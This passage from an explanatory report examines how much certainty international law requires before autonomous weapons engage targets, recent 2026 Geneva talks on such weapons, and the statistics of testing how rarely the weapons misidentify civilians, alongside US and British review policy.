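If the scores take the base rate into account, a weapon with a threshold of 0.90 attacks this vehicle, even though the only evidence about the vehicle itself suggests that it is civilian. Someone who equates reasonable certainty with a probability would accept this, because about nine in ten such attacks would hit a military vehicle. Someone who reads Article 57 as a duty to verify each objective would object that nobody has verified this one. A developer could satisfy both readings by also requiring the image itself to favour "target" by some minimum factor, which is the ratio that Neyman and Pearson's rule uses.

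A probability also depends on which cases one counts. In the invented example with snow, a score of 0.95 meant a 90 percent chance of being right over all images but a 52 percent chance in snow. A lawyer who asks how sure the attacker was would need to know which figure applied, and the commander might have seen only the average.

### Should the standard vary with the stakes?

Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the law of targeting*, question the habit of treating the certainty required for an attack as one fixed threshold. If they are right, the same evidence could justify an attack in one situation but not in another.

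Some examples that seem to support a sliding standard don't settle the matter. A sentry who sees a car speeding towards a crowded checkpoint may shoot on weaker evidence than a planner who has a week to watch a house. But the law may demand less evidence from the sentry because someone with three seconds to decide can't feasibly gather more.

Two objects might each look 80 percent likely to be launchers, with the same images and the same opportunity to check. One seems to be about to fire at a city, and the other stands idle. Under a sliding standard, where the required certainty depends on the stakes, the attacker might strike the first and spare the second, because waiting could also lead to civilian deaths. A fixed standard would require the attacker to treat them alike, which guards against overrating a target's importance.

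The treaty's wording favours at least a fixed minimum level of certainty. Articles 50 and 52 do not mention a target's value. Value matters only under the rule of proportionality, which requires that expected civilian harm not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Under the cost rule, by contrast, a target's high value can directly lower the threshold. Value might still have some of this effect through proportionality if attackers counted the risk of misidentification as expected harm. For example, a 10 percent chance that a vehicle is a bus with 30 passengers would count as three expected deaths. However, proportionality covers harm to civilians in an attack on something else, and here the bus itself would be the object of the attack.

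### Approving a threshold before launch

Defenders of autonomous weapons can argue that a commander who approves a threshold before launch has already exercised the judgement that the law requires. The argument depends on four premises:

1. The law requires a person to judge, on the information available, that the objects of an attack are lawful targets.
2. This judgement may cover a class of objects instead of a single one.
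3. The commander knows how reliably the software picks out that class where the weapon will operate.
4. Nothing that would change the judgement happens between launch and impact, unless the weapon detects it or a person can stop the attack.

Few people dispute that a person must make the judgement, and Article 57 addresses those who "plan or decide upon" an attack. Digital Watch's *Chair summary highlights GGE on LAWS' work* reproduces a proposal from the Geneva talks under which a commander exercises judgement partly through constraints on the weapon and the parameters of its use. This supports the idea that a person can exercise judgement before launch, but it does not establish that approving a single confidence threshold is enough.

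An attacker can make one judgement about a whole class of objects only if everything in the class is a lawful target. Artillery crews fire at a column of enemy tanks without deciding about each one, and this is lawful because an enemy tank is a military objective whoever is driving it. This reasoning does not apply to lorries, which are lawful targets only while an army uses them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the Geneva Conventions, makes this distinction in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The paper would limit autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military "by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

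The argument will most often fail because the commander doesn't know enough about the software's reliability. In the earlier example, the same model and threshold produced one wrong attack in six or two in three, depending on the base rate, so a commander who approves a threshold without estimating the base rate can't tell which to expect. The commander also needs evidence that the scores are reliable in that terrain and weather. The US Air Force's missile-finding software shows that this can't be assumed. A commander who approves a threshold without this information is hardly judging who or what the weapon will hit.

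The assumption that nothing changes becomes less plausible the longer the weapon flies. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while and returned to civilian use before the strike. Suppose that an army borrows civilian lorries for two hours on average, and that the chance of a return is the same in every minute. If a commander approves an attack on such a lorry, the probability that it is civilian again *t* hours later is

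1 − e^(−*t*/2).

That is 4 percent after five minutes, 22 percent after half an hour and 86 percent after four hours. The software's score would not change, because the lorry looks the same. A tank keeps its military status, but its crew can surrender at any time.

So the argument works reasonably well for a weapon that searches a small stretch of sea for warships for ten minutes, if tests have shown that the weapon recognises them there. But at least two of the argument's premises don't hold for a munition that searches a whole district for lorries all afternoon.

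### Does each attack need its own judgement?

Critics of approving thresholds in advance object that the law requires doubt to be judged case by case. Article 50 concerns whether *a person* is a civilian, and the duty to cancel an attack arises when something becomes apparent about *the objective*. A commander who approved a threshold beforehand has not assessed the particular vehicle that the weapon later finds.

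The argument that a single judgement can cover a whole operation, because an "attack" can include many shots, is too broad, since it would let an army release 500 munitions over a province and call it one attack. A more careful argument is that the software assesses every object separately, as strictly as the commander has decided it must. But the software measures only how closely an object matches the target profile, so neither a person nor the software has assessed any legal doubt about a surrender or a change in the object's use.

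Defenders also point out that the law has never required an attacker to control a weapon until impact. An artillery crew can't recall a shell, even after noticing a mistake. Türkiye argued similarly in Geneva, rejecting any reading that would require "constant direct human control" during every phase of use. The point is correct, but a shell usually lands within a minute or two at a place that a person chose. A loitering munition may search for hours and choose the place itself, so the attacker's earlier judgement has more time to go out of date and could be wrong about more objects.

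A designer also can't avoid the duty to cancel an attack by leaving out the radio link. If a link is practical, choosing a weapon without one is arguably a failure to take a feasible precaution. Where jamming makes a link useless, the attacker can still shorten the flight, narrow the area or have the weapon hold fire. These limits help the judgement made before launch stay accurate, although a human still doesn't judge each target individually.

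### What the ICRC, the United States and the campaign want

The ICRC accepts that some autonomous attacks on military equipment can be lawful. It wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently anticipate and limit, and those that target people directly. It doubts that the second kind could be used in realistic combat without a serious risk of attacking civilians or wounded, sick or surrendering fighters. The proposed ban would cover any weapon whose target profile represents one or more people, so raising the weapon's confidence threshold would not make it lawful.

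Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition of civil society groups, likewise wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). In a statement to the March 2026 talks, the coalition argued that people can be meaningfully accountable only if they have meaningful control (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). It is hard to blame a commander who could not have foreseen which vehicle the weapon would choose, and it makes no sense to blame the software.

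The United States opposes a new binding treaty. The Straits Times' *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed* reports that the United States and Russia argue that existing law is sufficient. American delegates have also resisted the word "control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the United States, Israel and Russia opposed the phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", which many European states and the ICRC supported. The US directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Informed approval of a confidence threshold before launch could satisfy that wording. "Control" suggests that a person can still intervene after launch, which many militaries don't want to promise for weapons meant to work despite jamming.

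Russia's position is slightly different. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, its delegate called human control important but wanted each state to choose its form, and claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm. That could be true of a weapon that recognises its targets better than tired soldiers do, but measured error rates are needed to support the claim.

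### The Geneva text of September 2026

A group of government experts working under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons spent three years on a list of "elements" for a possible agreement. The group adopted the list by consensus early on 5 September 2026, at the end of a session that began the day before. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) noted that day that the text was not yet public, but the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later outlined it in open session. The text defines lethal autonomous weapons, affirms that the law of war applies to them, requires "control and human judgment" to ensure compliance, and includes measures to reduce risks and preserve responsibility.

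Neither his outline nor the published criticism mentions a required level of certainty. The closest provision requires that people be able to understand the weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. The draft that the ICRC discussed in August required the software's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets to be adequately predictable and reliable, which would have given lawyers a basis for asking about error rates. The final version drops the references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), which names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text. The final version also omits references to ethics and to the design and development of weapons.

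In a statement during the final week, Human Rights Watch (2026) asked the group to apply "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The word order in the chair's later wording clearly applies "human" only to "judgment", so a state could claim that software provides the control.

Before the adoption, the chair recorded the understanding that a "specific group of targets" in the definition means a group that the people planning the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation. If they specify only a category, such as all launchers in a district, and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the definition still covers the system. A state therefore can't avoid the definition by arguing that a commander chose the targets when the commander only approved a target profile and a threshold.

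### The review conference of November 2026

Supporters of a treaty went into the convention's review conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 20 November, with a large majority. On 29 October, 163 states voted in a UN General Assembly committee to move to negotiations, five voted against (the United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea) and nine abstained. Løvold's *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (2026) reports these figures and describes a draft mandate by the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer for 15 days of negotiations a year and a draft protocol by 2028. Seven countries had wanted the draft by 2027. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots also asked for a one-year deadline, in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026).

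The convention works by consensus, so the majority could not outvote the opponents. Early on 21 November, the conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president explained that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop". He expected the work to clarify which weapons states can prohibit under the law of war and which they can only regulate.

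Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and stressed that a binding treaty remained possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Until at least 2028, each state will probably continue to decide for itself how much doubt is acceptable when its weapons engage a target. Adopting a protocol after that would again require consensus, and the convention's most recent protocol, on explosive remnants of war, dates from 2003.

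## How much testing would show that false engagements are rare?

A state that has decided how many false engagements it will accept still has to show that its weapon stays below that number. This can take tens of thousands of test encounters, even for one kind of object in one kind of weather. Very few armies can stage that many with real vehicles, so most of the testing would have to happen in simulation, and the results would be only as reliable as the simulator.

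### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that the weapon attacks a non-target it meets. It then holds fire with probability 1 − *p*, and if the encounters are independent, it gets through *n* of them without an error with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so

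*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the statistical rule of three, 300 encounters without a false engagement show that the rate is probably below 1 percent. To show that it is probably below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 encounters without a false engagement. Even at a rate of one in 10,000, if 500 munitions each passed 200 civilian vehicles, about ten of the munitions would attack one.

A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so a test that allows one error needs roughly 47,000 encounters to support the same claim. Testers have to set the number of encounters and permitted errors beforehand. If they add encounters after each error until the bound looks acceptable, the 95 percent confidence level no longer holds.

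A weapon can also meet the requirement and still fail the test. If its true rate of false engagements is one in 30,000 encounters, it has only a 37 percent chance of completing 30,000 encounters without one. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need a true rate of about one in 285,000, far lower than the rate the test is meant to demonstrate.

### Ten protected classes in twelve conditions

The average error rate can be low even if the rate for ambulances or in snow is high, so a careful tester would make a separate claim for each type of protected person or object in each condition. Ten types and twelve conditions make 120 combinations. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 for each combination takes 3,000 encounters without a false engagement, or 360,000 in total. An unarmed drone that passed 20 test objects per flight and flew ten times a day would need almost five years to complete them.

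Even 360,000 encounters is a low estimate. If the weapon were slightly worse than the limit in all 120 combinations, about six combinations would pass by luck. To keep the chance of even one false claim below 5 percent, testers can limit the chance of a false pass in each combination to 5 percent divided by 120. This raises the requirement to about 7,800 encounters per combination and 930,000 overall.

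The encounters also have to be independent. If 3,000 of them come from 30 ambulances filmed 100 times each, and the software misidentifies a given ambulance either nearly always or nearly never, the testers effectively have 30 results. The upper bound on the false engagement rate is then about 10 percent rather than 0.1 percent.

An unarmed drone over a peacetime motorway could record real encounters with tens of thousands of different cars and lorries within days. If there are no military vehicles on the road, the software makes an error whenever it scores a vehicle above the engagement threshold, so nobody has to label the footage. But motorway traffic includes few ambulances and no surrendering soldiers, so the results can support a claim about ordinary traffic and very little else.

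### Testing in a simulator

Simulation can easily supply the numbers, although the French radar researchers' 648,000 images all showed the same ten vehicle models.

The main danger is that developers test the software in the simulator they used to train it, so the simulator's mistakes are in both sets of images and don't show up as errors. For example, software that recognises ambulances by their clean white paint will pass 360,000 tests in which every ambulance is clean and white. Testing on simulated images held out of training shows whether the network has memorised its training images, but not whether the simulator resembles the world. The regions in Dolgov's spacecraft experiment passed such a test but failed on real photographs.

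A second simulator built by a different team can expose some of these mistakes, but not the ones both simulators share, such as leaving out a type of ambulance.

Testers therefore have to validate a simulator against real encounters before relying on it for tests. They fly an unarmed drone past real vehicles and record the positions, weather and light. They then rebuild each encounter in the simulator, run the same software on the real and simulated versions, and compare the results case by case.

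Comparing only the total numbers of real and simulated errors can mislead. If the software makes 20 errors in the real encounters and 20 in the simulated ones, but only two occur in the same encounters, the simulator has predicted the number of errors correctly but missed 18 of the 20 real ones. There is then little reason to trust its total for a different town or season. A successful validation also covers only the conditions in which the testers flew. A simulator that predicts errors well in a dry desert may still predict them poorly on wet roads.

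### Correcting the simulation with real cases

Testers can use the matched encounters to correct a large simulated test. They estimate the simulator's error on the matched cases and subtract it:

estimated real rate = rate in the large simulation − (simulated rate on matched cases − real rate on matched cases).

Here is an invented example. In 100,000 simulated encounters, the software wrongly decides to attack 1.0 percent of the time. The testers also have 1,000 matched encounters, with these results:

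| | Wrong in simulation | Right in simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in reality | 10 | 16 |
| Right in reality | 2 | 972 |

On the matched cases, the rate is 1.2 percent in simulation and 2.6 percent in reality, so the simulator understates it by 1.4 points. Adding this difference to the uncorrected estimate of 1.0 percent gives a corrected estimate of 2.4 percent.

The 95 percent margin of error is about 0.8 percentage points either way, compared with 1.0 for the 1,000 real encounters alone. Adding 100,000 simulated encounters therefore helped about as much as adding 400 real ones would have. The gain is small because the simulated and real results differed in 18 of the matched cases. If they had differed in only four, two in each direction, the matched cases would have given about the same precision as 6,300 real encounters. Improving the simulator can therefore help more than running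 a longer simulated test.

The correction stops working when errors are very rare. If the true rate is one in 10,000, there is a 90 percent chance that 1,000 real encounters contain no error at all. If the matched simulated encounters also contain none, the estimated correction is zero and the simulated rate stands unchanged. But the rule of three applies to the matched cases too. A thousand encounters without an error that occurs only in reality are compatible with such errors in up to 0.3 percent of encounters, 30 times the rate the testers want to rule out. In general,

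real rate ≤ simulated rate + share of encounters that go wrong only in reality.

Testers can bound the last term only with real encounters, unless they make further assumptions about the simulator. Showing that the term is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 real encounters, the same number that simulation was supposed to replace.

Comparing confidence scores gives testers more information from a small sample than comparing errors, because every matched case provides two scores even if the software makes no mistakes. If real ambulances score 0.1 higher on average than their simulated copies, testers can add 0.1 to all the simulated scores and recount how many pass the threshold. This assumes that the difference is the same for the few ambulances that score close to the threshold as for the rest. Testers have the least data on those few, so the result is better treated as a warning than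 as proof.

### Searching for rare failures

Testing on random encounters is an inefficient way to find rare errors. If one ambulance encounter in 1,000 takes place at dusk with mud over the markings, and the software attacks in 5 percent of those, this adds one false engagement per 20,000 ambulance encounters. A random test of 30,000 ambulance encounters would include about 30 of this kind and only one or two of these errors. If the testers instead simulate 3,000 muddy ambulances at dusk, they will see about 150 errors, and they can multiply the 5 percent error rate by one in 1,000 to get its contribution to the overall rate. This method, called importance sampling, requires the testers to have thought of this condition and to know how common it is.

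Another method approaches the failure in stages. Testers simulate 1,000 non-targets and keep the 100 with the highest scores. They then generate 1,000 variations of those, with small changes in angle, light or load, and again keep the top 100. If the top tenth passes the engagement threshold in the fourth round, the estimated rate is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 in 10,000,

from 4,000 simulated encounters. At random, 4,000 encounters would probably have contained no error. The variations have to keep the frequencies they would have in the field, or the estimate will be wrong. The method can also miss a failure that appears without warning, such as a bus that scores 0.97 because of an unusual roof rack when all similar buses score 0.10.

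An optimisation program can adjust a simulated scene until the software gives a civilian vehicle the highest possible score as a target. This often finds failures nobody had imagined, but it doesn't measure how frequently they would happen. Testers should then recreate the most worrying cases with real vehicles, because some will occur only because of a defect in the renderer.

A search that finds no false engagements may just have been a poor search. If it does find some and the developers retrain the software on those cases, the testers can no longer use them to measure the error rate and need new ones.

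### What a test report would contain

A useful report would give a separate false engagement rate for each protected class in each condition, along with the number of encounters and of different objects behind it. Part of such a report might look like this, with invented results from unarmed flights:

| Class and condition | Real encounters | Different objects or people | Wrong decisions to attack | 95% upper bound |
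|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buses, clear daylight | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Ambulances, clear daylight | 3,000 | 30 | 0 | 0.1% to 10% |
| Ambulances, snow | 60 | 60 | 1 | 8% |
| Actors surrendering, clear daylight | 40 | 40 | 3 | 18% |
| Ambulances, fog | 0 | 0 | – | no evidence |

The bound for ambulances in daylight is a range because it depends on how similarly the software treats repeated views of one vehicle. The last row matters as much as the others because it shows commanders that this test does not justify using the weapon in fog. Simulated results belong in a separate table, along with the evidence that the simulator predicts real errors.

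The report should also show calibration on real images, particularly for scores above the engagement threshold. It should list the types of unfamiliar object that the testers kept out of training and the share of each that passed the threshold. It should include missed targets, because software that never attacks would have no false engagements. Finally, it should state the exact software version and threshold tested and the conditions that the evidence covers, including the terrain, season, sensor, viewing angles, flight time and likely base rate.

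### Why a hit rate doesn't measure false engagements

Companies usually publish a different number. Ryan Tseng, president of the American company Shield AI, claimed that munitions using its Hivemind software hit their targets at a rate of 75 percent or more in real conflicts, according to Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law advertises that its add-on module, which costs from $150, raises hit rates two to five times, as Hindustan Times reports. Both figures come from sellers, but even independently confirmed hit rates would leave the danger to civilians open, as two invented weapons show:

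| | Weapon A | Weapon B |
|---|---|---|
| Launched | 100 | 100 |
| Hit an intended target | 75 | 75 |
| Crashed harmlessly or found nothing | 25 | 5 |
| Hit something else | 0 | 20 |

Both weapons have a hit rate of 75 percent. Weapon B's false engagement rate can't be calculated from its 20 wrong hits alone, because it also depends on how many non-targets the weapons passed. The rate is 1 percent if they passed 2,000 and 10 percent if they passed 200. A company can also raise its hit rate by lowering the engagement threshold, which makes the weapon more dangerous to people who aren't targets.

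If a person chose each target beforehand, as with Auterion's drones, the hit rate mainly measures how well the software follows an object.

### The trials in Ukraine and Arizona

Ukraine's defence ministry tested drones by a standard of this kind in September 2026. According to Hindustan Times, each drone had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, lock on to it and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. The ministry said a human decides whether to use the technology, and that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year.

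Following a moving vehicle from that distance is a demanding test of tracking. The reported requirements don't include ignoring a civilian vehicle, so a drone that attacked any vehicle could have met them. A simple addition would be to send a bus and an ambulance along the same track in some runs and count how often the drone locked on to them. If it locked on to neither in 30 runs each, the upper bound on the false lock-on rate for each vehicle would still be about 10 percent, though a very bad system would probably fail the test.

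The US Army plans a live flight test of its aided target recognition software at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. The software helps soldiers find targets and isn't an autonomous weapon. ExecutiveGov reports that the Army trained the models on images from a range of environments to find hidden or camouflaged targets. The Army has also tried the software with an operational unit and is now combining it with other software that coordinates groups of drones. The announcement doesn't include a date or error rates.

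Yuma would be a good place to collect matched encounters, since the Army can control which vehicles are there and rebuild the scenes in a simulator afterwards. But Yuma is in a desert, so results from there would be weak evidence of how the software would perform in a European town in winter. Testers would also need many civilian vehicles on the range, especially ones that resemble the targets, because otherwise the test would mainly measure missed targets.

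### What the US directive requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires tests showing that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt and take countermeasures, but it does not specify a maximum error rate or how many trials to run. The weapon must also be robust enough to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. Senior officials review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, but the deputy secretary of defense can waive this review for urgent military need.

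The rules may have changed in 2026. On 5 June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The Pentagon does not seem to have announced a new version, though it may have issued one without publicity. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) expressed concern about a rapid revision and asked what would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement.

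The directive matters more if the United States moves towards autonomous weapons. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. But in the targeting doctrine it approved in April 2026, the military foresees that it may have to adopt "completely autonomous systems", as NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports.

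### Fewer people to check the tests

The Pentagon's independent test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, checks whether major weapons work before troops receive them. It also belongs to the group that advises senior officials on autonomous weapons. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered its authorised civilian posts cut from 126 to 30. The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 within a year, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By February 2026, it covered only 15 of roughly 110 projects on one of the Pentagon's fast-track routes.

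Some of the removed programmes had finished testing or ended, so the drop overstates the loss of oversight. But in June 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The missing expertise included electronic warfare, which matters for a weapon that has to work despite jamming. The auditors identified a risk but did not identify a case in which a faulty weapon had reached troops.

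The same auditors had earlier found weaknesses in the rules for testing. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025) reports that two of the Pentagon's engineering policies, including the one on digital engineering, "do not describe specific processes" for applying leading test practices. Better policies would be particularly useful for simulated tests, where a developer can choose favourable conditions in many ways.

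Outsiders can now check less of the evidence. On 30 July 2026, the test office withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual reports from its public website. It argued that adversaries could use AI to combine the details into profiles of American weaknesses (The Straits Times, *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view*, 2026). This concern is reasonable for some details, such as the conditions in which a weapon fails to recognise tanks, which would help an enemy hide them, but it is a weaker argument for withholding how often the weapon mistakes ambulances for targets. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that the public reports help ensure that the military fixes dangerous faults. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Military Times, 2026) notes that the law requires the office to publish them.

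Plans for a new command could also change who does the testing. On 30 September, Hegseth ordered preparations for an autonomous warfare command by October 2027. A joint task force would handle operational testing as well as training and deployment, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*, and a Senate bill would give a similar command its own authority to run operational tests. People who will use a weapon can design realistic tests for it, but an organisation that also has to deploy autonomous weapons quickly has a reason to accept too little evidence. An independent office should therefore still check the results.

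### Article 36 reviews and British policy

Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article doesn't prescribe a test method or require states to publish their reviews, and only a minority of states are known to have a regular review procedure. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

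For an autonomous weapon, the reviewing lawyer needs much the same evidence as the commander. A weapon that can't reliably distinguish lorries from buses might be lawful at sea but unlawful in a town, so an approval should state where and how the military may use it. If the test report has no results for towns, the lawyer has no basis for approving use there. A short deadline can make it harder to get those results. In September 2026, Hegseth ordered that legal reviews of counter-drone weapons take no more than ten days after the reviewers receive the required information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That may be enough time to read a good test report, but not to run missing tests.

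In the United Kingdom, military lawyers review new weapons, but the Ministry of Defence doesn't normally publish the reviews. Its 2022 policy on AI opposes weapons that operate without meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement, and its principles include reliability and reducing bias and harm. A 2024 directive sets out how the armed forces should develop and test dependable AI. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is a report by the senior officers responsible for putting the policy into practice. The policy's principles don't set a maximum rate of false engagements, so the British system, like the American one, leaves that number to the people who approve each weapon.

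### When does an update invalidate the tests?

A test result applies to a particular combination of model, threshold, sensor and conditions of use. If developers only raise the threshold, the old upper bound on false engagements still holds. If they lower it, testers who kept the scores can recount the errors. A new camera or a retrained model can change the scores of all objects, so the old result may no longer hold.

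The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 requires new tests after a change to the weapon's operating state, such as one caused by machine learning. These tests are needed even when average accuracy improves, because an update that helps the software recognise a new launcher may also raise the target scores it gives to crane lorries.

Testers can save some work by replaying recorded encounters through the old and new versions of the software. The new false engagement rate can't exceed the old one plus the share of non-targets that only the new version would attack. If the old rate was below one in 10,000 and the new version adds no false engagements in 30,000 replayed encounters with non-targets, the new rate is probably below two in 10,000. This estimate requires that the developers didn't use the recordings for training and that the camera is the same. Replays also can't show what the camera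 would have seen if the new version had steered the drone elsewhere.

Frequent updates make full testing impossible. If units in the field updated a shared model every week, repeating the 360,000 encounters for each update would require almost 19 million encounters a year. An army could let the model learn continuously in unarmed scouts and transfer a fixed version to weapons only after testing it. The weapons would start recognising new vehicles later than the scouts, but commanders would know which test results applied to the version they were using.

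Hegseth's counter-drone order bars the military services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a "material change creates new risk". This makes sense for hardware, since repeating an identical test adds little. But with a learned model, it can be hard to tell whether a change is material without running the tests again. It would be safest to interpret the order as counting every retraining as a material change until a replay of the tests shows otherwise.

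Tests can also go out of date even if the software doesn't change, for instance when an enemy changes its camouflage or a relief agency brings in new vehicles. Somebody then has to notice that the weapon is encountering objects the tests didn't cover. In an October 2026 survey of ten American military AI projects, some of which identify targets, three officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some of the projects were at an early stage, so their teams may still arrange monitoring.
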